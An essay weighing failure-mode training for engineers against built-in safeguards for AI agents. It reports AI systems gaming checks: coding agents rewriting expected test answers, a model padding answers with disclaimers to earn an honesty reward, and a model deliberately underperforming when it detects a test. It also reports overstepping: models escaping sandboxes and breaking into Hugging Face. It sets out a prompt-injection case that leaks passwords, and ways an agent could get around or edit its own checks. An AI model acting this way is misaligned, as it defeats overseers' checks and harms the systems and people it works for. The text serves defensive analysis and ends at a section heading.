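# Does teaching all engineers how AI models fail make deployed AI safer?

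## What the training teaches and how it could prevent an incident

Many of the engineers who build on AI models, or supervise them, have never worked on AI safety. Some companies and regulators want all of these engineers to learn the main ways models fail, because they think someone who recognises a failure can stop it before it reaches a customer, or at least cut it short. Some critics would rather spend the money on tools that make mistakes hard to commit, and others on a small group of specialists whom everyone else must call when certain warning signs appear. No known trial has measured whether such a course lowers the number of AI incidents, so both sides have to argue from indirect evidence and from the steps by which a lesson could affect a running system.

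An incident is an event in which a deployed or internally used AI system caused harm or crossed a boundary that someone had set for it. A failure mode is a recurring way in which a model, or a system built on it, goes wrong. Failure-mode training teaches staff to recognise these failures and respond to them. It is meant for non-specialist engineers, who build, run or review systems that use AI but whose job is not AI safety, alignment (getting models to pursue the aims people intend) or security. Examples include a programmer who adds a chat assistant to a shop's website and a colleague who approves code that a model wrote.

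Failure-mode training is narrower and deeper than general AI literacy, which is the subject of an article in the European Union's AI Act. General AI literacy teaches office staff roughly what a chatbot is, why its answers need checking and which documents nobody should paste into it. Engineers need to know more because they decide what data a model receives, what it may do and which tests it must pass. Although "training" in the AI industry usually means having a computer adjust a model's internal numbers until its outputs improve, failure-mode training teaches people and does not change the model.

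### Three failures an engineer is likely to meet

**Specification gaming** occurs when a model scores well on the stated goal or test without doing what people wanted. Researchers also call it reward hacking, a term from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by strengthening whatever behaviour earned a high score. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses "reward hacking" only for exploits that models learn during training, and "specification gaming" for a finished model exploiting a flaw in the task someone gave it. Specification gaming by a finished model may often originate in reward hacking during training.

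Suppose a date function gives the wrong answer at the end of the month, and one test fails because of it. An engineer asks a coding agent, a model that can edit files and run commands, to make the tests pass. The agent changes the expected answer in the test file, so every test passes but the bug is still there. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists this as "test-oracle tampering". It also lists a subtler shortcut, in which the agent writes code that works only for the sample inputs in the visible tests.

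An informed engineer reads the changes to the tests before the changes to the code, asks why any expected answer changed, and tries a few cases the agent never saw. Some test edits are legitimate (a test may have to be skipped on an old operating system), so the engineer has to find the reason for an edit instead of rejecting it automatically. Unseen cases also have limits. *SpecBench* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Gabor and colleagues in which language models acting as judges detected reward hacking better than held-out tests did. It also cites a 2022 proof by Skalse and colleagues that almost every proxy for a goal can be hacked. Better tests make gaming harder, but the engineer should not expect them to rule it out.

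The problem also occurs outside coding. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that when it tried to reward honesty while training one of them, the model earned the reward by adding many disclaimers.

**Distribution shift** means that the inputs a model receives in use differ from those it was trained or tested on. Suppose a firm trains a model on two years of customer emails to sort urgent messages from routine ones, then launches a phone app where customers send six-word messages with no greeting or punctuation. The model still labels every message and no error appears in any log, but urgent complaints start to land in the slow queue. An engineer who has never heard of distribution shift would look for a bug in the code and find none. With training, the engineer would have kept a record of what the original emails looked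 like to compare with each week's traffic, and would ask a person to label a small sample of app messages before trusting the accuracy measured on emails.

With agents, the comparable worry is that they will carry a habit from one kind of task to another. While training its Mythos Preview model, Anthropic noticed the model writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that didn't mention one. Some training tasks had included a reviewer, and the habit had spread to the others. The company threw away three days of training to remove it. In a later experiment, its researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 sets of tasks that allowed cheating, then placed it in simulated cybersecurity work. The model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox (a closed test environment) and attack simulated outside systems. It had misbehaved less before the extra training. In both cases the training generalised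 badly, which can happen even if the inputs haven't drifted. The practical lesson for an engineer is still much the same, that good conduct on tested tasks is limited evidence about other tasks.

In a **prompt injection**, a language model follows instructions in text it was only supposed to read as data, such as a web page or an email. This can happen because the model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and any document it opens in one stream, with no hard barrier between instructions and data. For example, suppose a company lets an agent read incoming bug reports and post a first reply. A stranger files a report that ends with a request to include the server's configuration settings in the reply. Those settings contain passwords, and the agent posts them in public.

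An informed engineer assumes that some injected commands will succeed and limits the damage they can do. The engineer gives the agent no access to passwords and has a person approve each reply before it is sent. Instructing the agent to ignore commands in bug reports may not be enough, because the agent receives that instruction and the report in the same stream of text, and a cleverly worded report may still get past it.

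### What engineers do now

In all of these examples, an engineer looks at work that a model did, which is a growing part of the job. In a survey that Anthropic published in December 2025, its engineers and researchers reported using Claude in 60% of their work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase by May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. In its stock-market prospectus, Anthropic put Claude's share of code contributions above 90% for September 2026, as Montoro (2026) reported in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*. These figures measure different things, so they don't form a single trend line, but they all show engineers moving toward work where they "direct and review" more and write less code themselves.

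The volume of code has grown as well. Anthropic found that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity. The prospectus gives a factor of more than 45 for the following quarter. Part of that jump may come from counting differently. The prospectus figure is an average, and Montoro points out that Anthropic does not define a "contribution" or disclose how much of the generated code goes into use without human changes.

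Even at the lower figure of eight times the volume, an engineer who once had an hour to read a piece of code would have seven and a half minutes for the same amount if total reading time did not increase. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot read code as fast as Claude writes it.

People never see much of the work. About 30,000 agents were active on Anthropic's main internal platform at any time in August 2026, according to *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report on KSL. The company screens each action before it runs, and that month it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion actions. That comes to at least 21,000 blocked actions, or nearly 700 a day.

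A leading AI lab is an extreme case, and most firms are nowhere near these numbers, but the direction is similar elsewhere. Anthropic studied about 400,000 sessions in which some 235,000 people used its coding agent, Claude Code, between October 2025 and April 2026. People made most of the decisions about what to do and left Claude most of the decisions about how to do it. On GitHub, the largest site for shared code, the share of projects showing activity by coding agents more than doubled over roughly the same period.

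A course for people who build AI systems would concentrate on choosing data, writing instructions and designing tests. Reviewers also need to learn how to find failures quickly in finished work when the code looks tidy and the tests pass. People who assign work to AI agents need to know which permissions to withhold before the work begins, since they will not be watching most of it.

### What "safer" could mean

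Deployed AI could become safer because fewer incidents happen, because they do less damage, or because people detect them sooner. A measure can achieve one of these without achieving all three. Suppose a prompt injection tricks a support agent into leaking one customer's record every hour. An engineer who fixes the vulnerability before release prevents the incident. If the engineer instead limits the agent to the record of whichever customer is writing, the injection still works but exposes little. An alarm that cuts detection time from three days to three hours doesn't prevent the incident, but it reduces the number of leaked records from 72 to three.

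Counting incidents alone would capture only the first engineer's contribution. It could even make a good course look harmful, because people who have learned to recognise failures also report more of them. A company that wants to measure its course's effect has to decide beforehand which of these outcomes it wants.

### From a lesson to an averted incident

For a course to prevent an incident, an engineer who took it must have an *opportunity* to change the outcome, *recognise* the problem and *act* on it. The action must then *take effect*.

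An engineer's opportunity to prevent an incident depends on where the evidence was and who could see it. Anthropic looked back at past incidents on claude.ai, its chat service, and found that an automated review of every code change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind them before release. This is a rough indication of how often engineers have that opportunity, because it covers software bugs in general and a human reviewer might have found fewer.

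Of these links, a course works most directly on recognition. People can miss a problem even with the evidence on the screen. Anthropic found that human reviewers had dismissed some correct automated warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms. People can also notice a problem but misdiagnose it. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, OpenAI at first treated the event mainly as a security matter. It concluded only later that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*.

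People who notice a warning sign may not act on it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI had seen models escaping their sandbox in late May but let the evaluation continue. Even when people do act, the action may not work. The extra line telling an agent to ignore commands in bug reports may well fail, while Anthropic's decision to discard three days of training worked, at least for the habit in question.

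The links multiply, and a small calculation shows what that does to the result. *All the numbers in it are invented.* Take 100 incidents that would happen if nobody stepped in. In 40% of them an engineer has an opportunity to change the outcome. Training raises the share of engineers who recognise the problem by 15 percentage points. Half of those who recognise it act, and 80% of the actions work:

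100 × 0.40 × 0.15 × 0.50 × 0.80 = 2.4 incidents averted

With a 15-point gain in recognition across the 40 opportunities, engineers would recognize six more problems, act on three of them, and prevent 2.4 incidents. More than 97 of the 100 incidents would still happen, even though these assumptions are not especially pessimistic and a 15-point gain would be a respectable result for a course.

Because the formula is a product, doubling any one of the numbers doubles the answer. Adding the same number of percentage points to each gives a different picture:

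| Link | Invented value | Averted if 10 points higher | Averted at the highest possible value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunity | 40% | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Gain in recognition | 15 points | 4.0 | 11.2 (if 30% recognised the problem before the course) |
| Action | 50% | 2.9 | 4.8 |
| Effect | 80% | 2.7 | 3.0 |

The gain in recognition affects the answer most, because it is the smallest number in the chain and could increase the most. On these assumptions, the number of incidents averted depends heavily on the quality of the course. A course that raised recognition by only five points would avert 0.8 incidents.

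In the table, only the engineers' knowledge changes. The company could also make it easier to act, for example by letting any engineer halt a release. That would help everyone who recognises a problem, including those who didn't need the course. If 30% recognised it before training, raising the share of them who act from 50% to 75% would avert another 2.4 incidents, as many as the training would. Doing both would avert 6.0, more than the two gains added together, because the engineers who learned to recognise the problem would also be more likely to act. If 60% of engineers already recognised the problem, raising the share who act by one percentage point would avert more incidents than raising the share who recognise it by one point.

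The real values could be far from the invented ones. With opportunity at 20%, a recognition gain of five points, action at 30% and effect at 60%, the course averts about 0.2 incidents in 100. With opportunity at 60%, a recognition gain of 30 points, action at 70% and effect at 90%, it averts about 11. Neither set of values is absurd, yet the results differ by a factor of more than sixty. The formula also leaves out false alarms. An engineer who has learned to suspect every edited test will sometimes stop work that was fine, and after enough of those stops, colleagues may start to ignore warnings.

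## The case for teaching every engineer

Supporters of teaching every engineer argue first that product teams constantly make decisions that affect safety, usually without thinking of them as safety decisions. In the bug-report example, somebody had decided what the agent could read, what it could reach and whether it could post without approval. Product teams also choose the tests a model has to pass before release, and they are well placed to notice that six-word app messages look nothing like the emails in the test set. A specialist can review these choices later, but only if someone thinks to ask.

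### A hundred developers to one auditor

Software companies had already faced the same problem in security. *Training Developers to Code Securely* (Ryan, Roedig and Stol, 2024) cites research by Thomas and colleagues reporting that developers often outnumber security auditors by more than a hundred to one. If each of a hundred developers finished five changes a week, an auditor who spent a full 40-hour week reading them would have just under five minutes for each. If coding agents multiplied the number of changes by eight, as they have at Anthropic, the auditor would have 36 seconds for each.

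In practice an auditor would review only the risky changes. But the developer who wrote a change is often the one who has to flag it as risky, so even a company that relies on auditors needs developers who can recognise a risk. The ratio comes from security, and companies may employ more or fewer AI safety specialists per engineer. Automated review can also do some of the reading.

Few developers seem to get any preparation for this role. Ryan and colleagues asked 962 people who write code regularly whether anyone had ever offered them training in software security or privacy where they work. Only 39.6% said yes, 51.5% said no, and the rest said the question did not apply to them. Of the 381 who said yes, 40 described training in general computer security, such as how to avoid phishing emails, 27 described only privacy training, 19 wrote about something else, and 75 did not describe the training.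 The remaining 220, or 22.9% of the whole sample, described training in writing secure code. Even if all 75 who gave no description had taken such a course, the share would be only about 31%.

Those 220 descriptions vary widely. Thirty-five people seemed to have continuous training, while 31 had a course once a year or only once. Some praised their company's courses, and one described a ritual of signing a document to confirm having read it. Five said they did not or could not attend, including one who blamed project pressure. The answers averaged only 78 characters, so they are weak evidence of how common any feature of the training was.

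The lead author recruited people through personal contacts, a conference talk and social media, which may have attracted developers who already cared about security. If so, the true share with training could be even lower. The survey covers secure coding, so it doesn't measure how many engineers have learned about AI failures. But most developers in the sample had not been taught secure coding, even though security failures were already well known.

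Supporters also see harm in offering no training. Arizon-Peretz and colleagues, quoted by Ryan and colleagues, argued that when a company provides no effective training in security and privacy, employees may conclude that they aren't really expected to deal with either. On this view, engineers can infer from the mere existence of a course that understanding how AI models fail is part of their job, though a dull compulsory video could suggest the opposite.

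### New failures, and names for them

A tool can block a failure only after somebody has described it well enough to build the tool. Nobody is likely to have written a check for notes to an imaginary reviewer before Anthropic's model began to produce them. An engineer who knows that habits can spread between tasks has some chance of treating such a note as a warning instead of a quirk. (Anthropic has many specialists on hand, so the episode is weak evidence about what a programmer at an online shop would notice.)

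A course can go out of date too. If it only lists last year's failures, an engineer who has memorised them may be no better prepared for a new failure than the tool is. So the course has to teach patterns, and someone has to keep revising it. Ryan and colleagues reviewed work on what makes secure-coding training good, and most of it stated or implied that companies should keep improving their courses. Thomas and colleagues interviewed a security auditor who described periodically looking at the mistakes developers were making and giving a very small amount of training on just those. A company could do the same with its AI incidents if it records them.

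Naming a failure may help a warning reach people who can act on it. If an engineer writes to another team that the support agent is "acting weird on the reviews page", the message may sit unread for a day. If the engineer writes instead that someone may be injecting prompts through customer reviews, the team knows which input to cut off and which of the agent's permissions to remove first. A wrong name can also mislead people, as when OpenAI first treated the Hugging Face break-in mainly as a security matter.

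A message that uses a term like "reward hacking" is useful only if the sender and the recipient mean the same thing by it. AI researchers do not all use that term in the same sense, but a company can agree on its own definition. This favours teaching every engineer, because a term that only the safety team understands is of little use in a message from anyone else.

### The 2013 defence of awareness training

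Security professionals had much of this argument in 2013, after the security writer Bruce Schneier argued that training ordinary users was generally a waste of time. Kennedy, a former chief security officer at a company of more than 20,000 people, replied in *The Debate on Security Education and Awareness* (2013) that Schneier had misunderstood the purpose of such programmes. He said they were meant to teach employees enough to notice something out of the ordinary and tell the security team, not to make them experts, much as people who know no medicine can take an aspirin for a headache and go to a doctor with a serious injury.

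Kennedy's main reason was that a security team cannot grow as fast as the business it protects, and its technology will not stop most hackers, so he wanted "20,000 sensors" instead of a handful of enthusiasts. He called the awareness programme the most important one he had run, and among the cheapest for what it returned. But he agreed with critics that the traditional hour of multiple-choice questions on a computer had failed, and he thought companies should replace it with regular conversations about recent breaches and the reasons for the rules.

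Kennedy, who ran a security consultancy, argued from experience and gave no measurements. His satisfaction with his own programme does not show how many attacks it stopped. His defence is also hard to test. He wrote that a programme that isn't producing results needs a different message and shouldn't be thrown out. Anyone who follows that rule can blame every failure on a bad course and never has to conclude that teaching doesn't work. A fairer version would specify in advance what a good course contains and what result would count against teaching.

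His argument applies only partly to engineers. An office worker who gets a suspicious email can do little except leave it alone and report it, but an engineer can remove an agent's access to passwords the same afternoon, without waiting for a specialist. So if teaching is worthwhile for the office worker, it should be worth more for the engineer. However, a rewritten test is harder to notice than a suspicious email, because it sits among hundreds of legitimate changes, while the email at least looks like it came from a stranger.

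### What European law requires

The EU wrote a mild version of this idea into law. Article 4 of its AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025 to providers, which develop AI systems or put them on the market, and to deployers, which use them. It originally required them to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff and others who operate AI on their behalf, as quoted in Data Protection Report's *AI literacy the Commission's pointers on building your programme* (2025).

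The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced that text. Since 27 July 2026, providers and deployers have had to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", taking into account what their staff already know, the context of use and the people affected. A new sentence adds that they need not guarantee any specific level of literacy in any individual. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) says the law now requires no specific outcome. An employer whose course taught nobody anything could have breached the old wording, but could now at least argue that it had taken measures.

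The legislators explained the change in the regulation's preamble. They still called AI literacy crucial for informed decisions, but said that a strict duty did not suit every kind of organisation and placed an extra burden on smaller firms in particular. They gave no evidence on whether the original duty had reduced harm, and it had had little time to do so. Under the timetable in the European Commission's *AI Literacy*, a set of questions and answers on the original article, national authorities would begin enforcing the duty at the start of August 2026, about a week after the softer text took effect.

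That guidance was already lenient. Employers had to give staff a general understanding of AI, consider whether they were building systems or only using them, and work out what employees needed to know about the particular risks. They did not have to measure anyone's knowledge. The Commission thought employers could normally treat people with a degree or experience in AI development as AI-literate without further action, depending on the tool and their qualifications. But it also told employers to ask whether these staff knew all the risks of the organisation's systems and how to avoid them. This second point matters more for failure-mode training, because someone can know how to build a model without ever having thought about what an agent might do with a stranger's bug report.

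In *AI literacy*, its guidance on the new wording, Germany's Bundesnetzagentur prescribes no format and asks for no certificates. The regulator recommends that organisations document what they taught, for how long and to whom, and suggests three stages of content, from the basics to training for particular roles. It also warns that authorities may treat a lack of literacy as a breach of a duty of care, especially if harm results. An employer therefore still has a reason to train people well, even though nobody will test them.

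The amended article requires the Commission to publish practical examples. It also requires the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives, to adopt recommendations with common objectives. Member states presented their literacy work to the Board on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026).

Lewis Silkin notes that Article 26(2) of the Act gives deployers of high-risk systems, such as some of those used in employment or critical infrastructure, more specific duties on competence and training. The amendment postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for those built into regulated products. It also covers cases where another company takes over legal responsibility for a high-risk system, for instance by changing what the system is for. The original provider must then tell the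 new one about "known limitations and failure modes", unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk use. This is closer to failure-mode training than anything in Article 4, but it only obliges one company to inform another, and the company that receives the information decides whether to pass it on to its engineers.

### What the model developers commit to

Companies that build the most capable general-purpose models can also sign an EU code of practice. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), Measure 8.3 of the code requires these companies to promote a healthy risk culture and ensure that the people assigned responsibility for risk take a reasoned and balanced approach to it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives examples of what this means for other staff, such as regular reminders of the whistleblower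 policy and freedom to challenge decisions internally. These measures could help staff report problems they have noticed, but do not teach them how to recognise problems in the first place.

The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) supplies some common vocabulary. It defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not, and its definition of deception includes a model deliberately underperforming because it has detected a test. Its list of risky tendencies includes unreliable performance and collusion between models. A training team could build a syllabus from these entries, although they were written for assessing large-scale risks, not for everyday software review.

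AI companies' published commitments barely cover this subject. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the safety frameworks of 12 AI companies, and eight scored 10% or lower on risk culture. Anthropic scored 50% because it committed to "mandatory periodic infosec training". Information security is related, but an engineer could complete that training without learning why a coding agent might rewrite a test.

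These grades measure what a company has put in one kind of document, and its internal teaching may go well beyond that. Google DeepMind, for example, describes its framework as a complement to Google's existing responsibility and safety practices, so the framework may well leave out courses for engineers. Even if a company listed all its courses and announced that 99% of its engineers had completed one, outsiders would not know whether anyone had caught a failure because of it.

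### Which links have evidence behind them

Opportunity has the most support of the four links. Engineers choose permissions, data and tests, and developers outnumber auditors by too much for specialists to plausibly make or check all of those choices. It is less clear how often a different choice by an engineer would have changed the outcome of an AI incident. A team that buys a finished assistant from a vendor may have few settings to change, and its engineers cannot alter how the vendor trained the model.

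On recognition, supporters infer that engineers lack knowledge from the gap in teaching that the survey shows. The inference is reasonable but incomplete, because some engineers learn from colleagues or from their own mistakes. A course also might not close the gap. Ryan and colleagues found no earlier research that focused mainly on whether secure-coding training makes code more secure, though they still consider training essential as one of several layers of protection.

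The evidence is mixed on whether engineers act on what they learn. Ryan and colleagues describe an internal hacking competition at Dropbox, the file-storage company, after which developers seemed less overconfident and more comfortable dealing with the security team, which presumably makes them quicker to contact it. But the same review mentions research in which developers had to store passwords, a task that plainly calls for security, and did not apply what they knew about security unless asked.

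Supporters mostly assume the last link, that an engineer's action will take effect. Kennedy's sensors help only if somebody responds to them. If each of his 20,000 employees raised one false alarm a year, the security team, which he already considered too small, would receive about 80 every working day. Engineers who can fix problems themselves would raise fewer alarms, and precise descriptions would make alarms quicker to check. Whether training everyone reduces the specialists' workload or overwhelms them depends on how many of the warnings are right, and Kennedy gave no figure for that.

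## The case for building protection into the tools

If a tool makes a mistake impossible, nobody has to notice the mistake, report it or check the report. Some critics of universal training would therefore rather fund safe defaults, which are tools or settings that prevent an error unless someone deliberately overrides them. Christoph Kern, a security engineer at Google, has made this case in detail for ordinary software, where there is far more evidence than for AI agents.

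### Why developers who know the rule still break it

Kern points out in *Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety* (2024) that programmers have had sound advice on secure design for almost 50 years, yet the same few kinds of flaw have stayed on lists of the worst vulnerabilities for years or even decades. He argues that this is because teams find the advice too difficult to follow consistently in practice.

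One of his examples involves memory. A C or C++ program has to release each piece of memory when it has finished with it, and must not use that piece afterwards. Suppose a developer notices that a program never releases certain objects, and adds a line to release them. Code in a file the developer has never opened still uses those objects after that line runs. The developer knew the rule, and the new line looks correct by itself, but the program now has a memory-safety flaw that an attacker may be able to exploit.

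*Safe Coding* (Kern, 2025) uses the term "safety precondition" for a condition that must be true immediately before an operation runs for the operation to be safe. In a large program, whether the condition is true can depend on code that someone else wrote in another module. For example, a course can teach developers to ask whether anything still uses an object, but it can't give them the answer for a particular program.

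Repetition makes the problem worse. Large web applications can have hundreds of places where one mistake exposes the whole application. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 300 such places and developers handle each one correctly 99% of the time. If the mistakes are independent, about 95% of such applications will have at least one. A course that cut the error rate by nine-tenths would be an exceptional result, but it would still leave about 26% of applications with at least one mistake.

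In Kern's experience, testing and scanning find only a fraction of these mistakes after developers have made them. He therefore treats a tool that allows the mistake as flawed, and thinks the tool's designers should fix it.

### A database query that strangers cannot rewrite

Programs send commands to many databases in a language called SQL. Suppose a shop's website looks up orders by building a SQL command that includes whatever the customer types. In an attack called SQL injection, a stranger types an order number followed by extra SQL, and the database runs all of it, perhaps returning every customer's orders. Developers are usually advised to write the command with a placeholder and pass the customer's text separately, so that the database treats it only as a value. That works when developers remember to do it, but the function that runs the command cannot check whether they did, because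 it receives a string of characters with no record of who wrote which part.

Google's remedy was to make its database functions require a type called TrustedSqlString instead of plain strings. A TrustedSqlString can be created only from trusted sources, chiefly text that programmers typed into the source code. A developer who tries to add the customer's words to the command gets an error before the program can run, even if the developer doesn't know what SQL injection is. A command that uses a placeholder for those words is accepted.

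Some code needs to perform the dangerous operation directly. An automated check blocks such code by default, and specialists review the module before adding it to a list of exceptions. When the check blocks someone, the error message should point to the safe alternative. Kern argues that this guides developers better than a compulsory course on a fixed date, because they get the advice when they need it and can't forget it. He gives no figures comparing the two. His reasoning is convincing for mistakes that a check can detect, but less useful for bad decisions that software can't distinguish from ordinary ones.

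### What Google measured

Google also used this method against cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to run the attacker's code in another user's browser. Around 2014, it was finding tens of these flaws a year in each large application such as Gmail. By 2025, according to Kern, hundreds of complex applications built on the protected frameworks together averaged less than one report a year. Hundreds of applications that use the safe database functions had gone more than a decade without a reported SQL injection flaw. A small team of specialists maintains the protections for thousands of developers.

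These are Google's figures about its own method. They have no control group and count only flaws that somebody found and reported. Google's developers may also have had security training throughout. But the two kinds of flaw still ranked second and third on a 2023 industry list of stubborn weaknesses, so they had not disappeared elsewhere, and it is hard to explain so large a drop at Google without the method.

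Google began writing more of the new code for Android, its phone operating system, in languages such as Rust, which prevent most memory mistakes automatically. Memory-safety flaws made up 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 and 24% in 2024. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reported that they fell below 20% for the first time in 2025. A share can also fall because other flaws have become more common. If the number of other flaws had stayed the same, a fall from 76% to 20% would mean 92% fewer memory-safety flaws. If the number of other flaws had doubled, it would still mean 84% fewer.

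Vander Stoep also reports that Google has found one potential memory-safety flaw in roughly five million lines of Android's Rust, compared with its historical rate of close to 1,000 per million lines of C and C++. One flaw is too few to give a precise rate, and people have had longer to search the older code, but these problems are unlikely to explain a more than thousandfold difference.

Rust, the safer language, did not slow the developers down. Rust changes spent about 25% less time in review than C++ changes, and the team rolled back medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. Vander Stoep suspects that the team's growing expertise in Rust explains much of the improvement in review times, so developers still had something to learn.

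Replacing old code is expensive, though AI may lower the cost. Google's security team used AI to translate giflib, an image-processing library, from C to Rust without making it slower, according to InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026). The translations still needed human oversight.

### Schneier's exception for developers

In his 2013 essay *On Security Awareness Training*, which provoked Kennedy's defence of such training, Schneier argued that designers should build systems that stay safe whatever a user clicks. He thought that users rarely see the connection between what they do and what later goes wrong, and that security advice changes too quickly for them to keep up. Even if four-fifths of employees learn not to click on dangerous links, he wrote, attackers can still get in through the other fifth. He was less hostile to teaching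 than the essay's reputation might suggest, and wrote that training works better when the rules are simple and the danger is large and obvious, as in HIV prevention.

But Schneier wanted companies to spend money on security training for developers. He thought developers could acquire expertise in a fast-changing field, and that raising their average performance would make the whole system more secure. The first reason applies well to engineers who work with AI, but the second depends on how a company's systems connect. Suppose ten teams each run an agent, and eight of the teams are trained. If each agent can read only its own team's data, the training helps protect eight sets of data. If all ten agents share an account that can read everything, an attacker can reach all the data through a mistake by either untrained team.

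Hansen and Kern (2024), in *Tackling cybersecurity vulnerabilities through Secure by Design*, reject Schneier's line between developers and users because "Developers are users, too". Tools influence how many mistakes developers make, much as a product's design influences its customers' mistakes. This argument is persuasive for a precaution repeated hundreds of times, but Schneier's case for training developers better fits a decision that an engineer makes once and has time to think about, such as what a new agent may access.

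### Why hospital reviews rank training low

Hospitals have a formal ranking of remedies that places changing the system above teaching people. After a serious error or near miss, a small team investigates the causes and recommends remedies. *RCA2 Improving Root Cause Analyses and Actions to Prevent Harm*, the Institute for Healthcare Improvement's guide for these teams, ranks remedies higher if they depend less on people remembering to do a task correctly. The US Department of Veterans Affairs developed the ranking in 2001 from one that other industries had long used to protect workers. The ranking doesn't cover AI, so the right-hand column below is only an analogy.

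| Strength | Hospital example | Possible counterpart for AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger | Tubing that physically fits only the correct connector | An agent account that cannot open passwords |
| Intermediate | Two nurses calculate a high-risk dose independently | An engineer writes tests without seeing the agent's code |
| Intermediate | Staff practise in simulations, with refresher sessions | Engineers practise stopping a staged prompt injection |
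| Weaker | One person calculates a dose and another reviews it | An engineer reads code that an agent wrote |
| Weaker | A new written policy | A memo telling engineers to check edited tests |
| Weaker | A demonstration of hard-to-use equipment | A lecture on failure modes |

The guide's main reason is that a well-trained, well-intentioned person who makes an error was working in conditions that made the error easy. Retraining that person may keep them from repeating it, but everyone else still works in the same conditions. The effects of wider training fade as staff leave and people forget even a high-profile event. The guide says training is often necessary to make people proficient, but it advises against using training alone and calls for at least one intermediate or stronger remedy from each review team. The Joint Commission's *guidelines for development of strong corrective actions*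 repeat this position but cite the same report, so they add no independent evidence.

If the analogy holds, human review of an agent's finished code is also a weak remedy, though many companies depend on it. An engineer who reads a tidy solution first may miss the same case the agent missed. Someone who writes tests from the original request is more likely to cover it.

Patient safety review teams often recommend training anyway. *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking* examined 300 investigations containing 1,006 recommendations, some of which fell into more than one category. Training and education made up 16% of the resulting 1,314 classifications. Overall, 6% of the classifications were strong and 43% were weak. Only a fifth of the investigations included any strong recommendations.

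The ranking rests partly on engineering judgment, but research on workplace injuries broadly supports it. Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues (2022), in *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, reviewed 100 studies and found that engineering controls, such as machine guards, reduced injuries more than other approaches. The controls were especially effective when nobody at the workplace had to decide to use them. Safety training was ineffective on its own, though the reviewers considered the evidence on training limited or insufficient. Their searches ended in July 2015. A machine guard also addresses a hazard that changes little from year to year, while a new version of a model can fail in new ways.

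*Learning from high risk industries may not be straightforward* (Liberati, Peerally and Dixon-Woods, 2017) argues that such rankings are too crude. The researchers used the older industrial ranking to classify 42 safety measures planned by teams at four British hospitals. Thirty-five fell into a single weak category, which included measures as different as staff training, a trolley of equipment for treating sepsis and the reorganisation of shifts. Training itself can mean a lecture or an immersive group simulation. Liberati and colleagues argue that how well a remedy fits the hazard matters more than its rank. If people don't know a procedure, teaching them may work better than new equipment.

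The hospital guide ranks simulation training above ordinary training, which partly answers this objection. Liberati and colleagues classified plans but did not measure whether patients came to less harm, so their study is stronger evidence against choosing remedies by rank than for training. For AI, the matching question is whether engineers miss an edited test because they don't know that agents edit tests or because they have 400 other changes to read.

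### Safe defaults for AI agents

In the bug-report example, a stranger used text in a report to trick an agent into posting passwords in public. *Least privilege*, the principle of giving an agent only the access its task requires, would have prevented that. If the agent's account cannot open the server's configuration settings, the agent cannot copy passwords from them, however a report is worded.

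Limiting outbound traffic to approved addresses would stop the agent from sending data to a stranger's server. It would not have stopped this leak, because the data left through the agent's public reply. Requiring a person to approve each reply would guard against such leaks, provided the person reads it. After several hundred harmless replies, automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking) may lead the person to approve a dangerous one.

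*Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety* describes software, called a safe proxy, that Google places between its engineers and its live systems. The proxy can check whether a requested action is safe, require approval from more than one person, and limit how quickly anyone can perform destructive actions. A company could send its AI agents' actions through the same kind of software. A limit of ten deletions an hour would give people time to notice a bad deletion before an agent had deleted 10,000 records, though it would not prevent the mistake.

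Companies can also write a rule once and apply it to every session, for example by adding "do not change an existing test without asking" to every coding agent's instructions. Engineers then don't have to remember the rule, although the agent may still break it. An automated review can enforce the rule outside the model by blocking any change to an expected answer until a second person approves it. If the review only issues a warning, people can dismiss it, as Anthropic's reviewers dismissed some correct warnings about flawed training tasks.

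Prompt injection is harder to prevent by design than SQL injection because a language model cannot receive the command and the customer's text separately, as a database can. A programmer could create a "TrustedPrompt" type that accepts only the developers' own words, but an agent limited to that type could never read a user's bug report. As of December 2026, no known fix protects an agent that has to read strangers' text as completely as the safe query type protects a database. Filters and training models to resist injected commands make each attempt less likely to succeed. But if each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

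So the protections with real guarantees limit what the agent can do after it has read the text. Some harm is still possible, since an agent with no access to passwords can still post an insulting or false reply. But the engineers can work out the worst case from the list of permissions, without predicting how the model will respond to every possible report.

Kern's protections also assume well-intentioned developers. A determined programmer could get around TrustedSqlString by rebuilding a stranger's text one character at a time from approved characters. Kern does not consider this a significant problem at Google, because trusted developers are very unlikely to write such obviously inappropriate code. A coding agent that rewrites tests to make them pass might write it anyway. If the agent can edit the list of exceptions, it might also add its own module. A company that lets agents write most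 of its code should therefore keep the checks and the list where the agents cannot change them.

### How much depends on the choice of model

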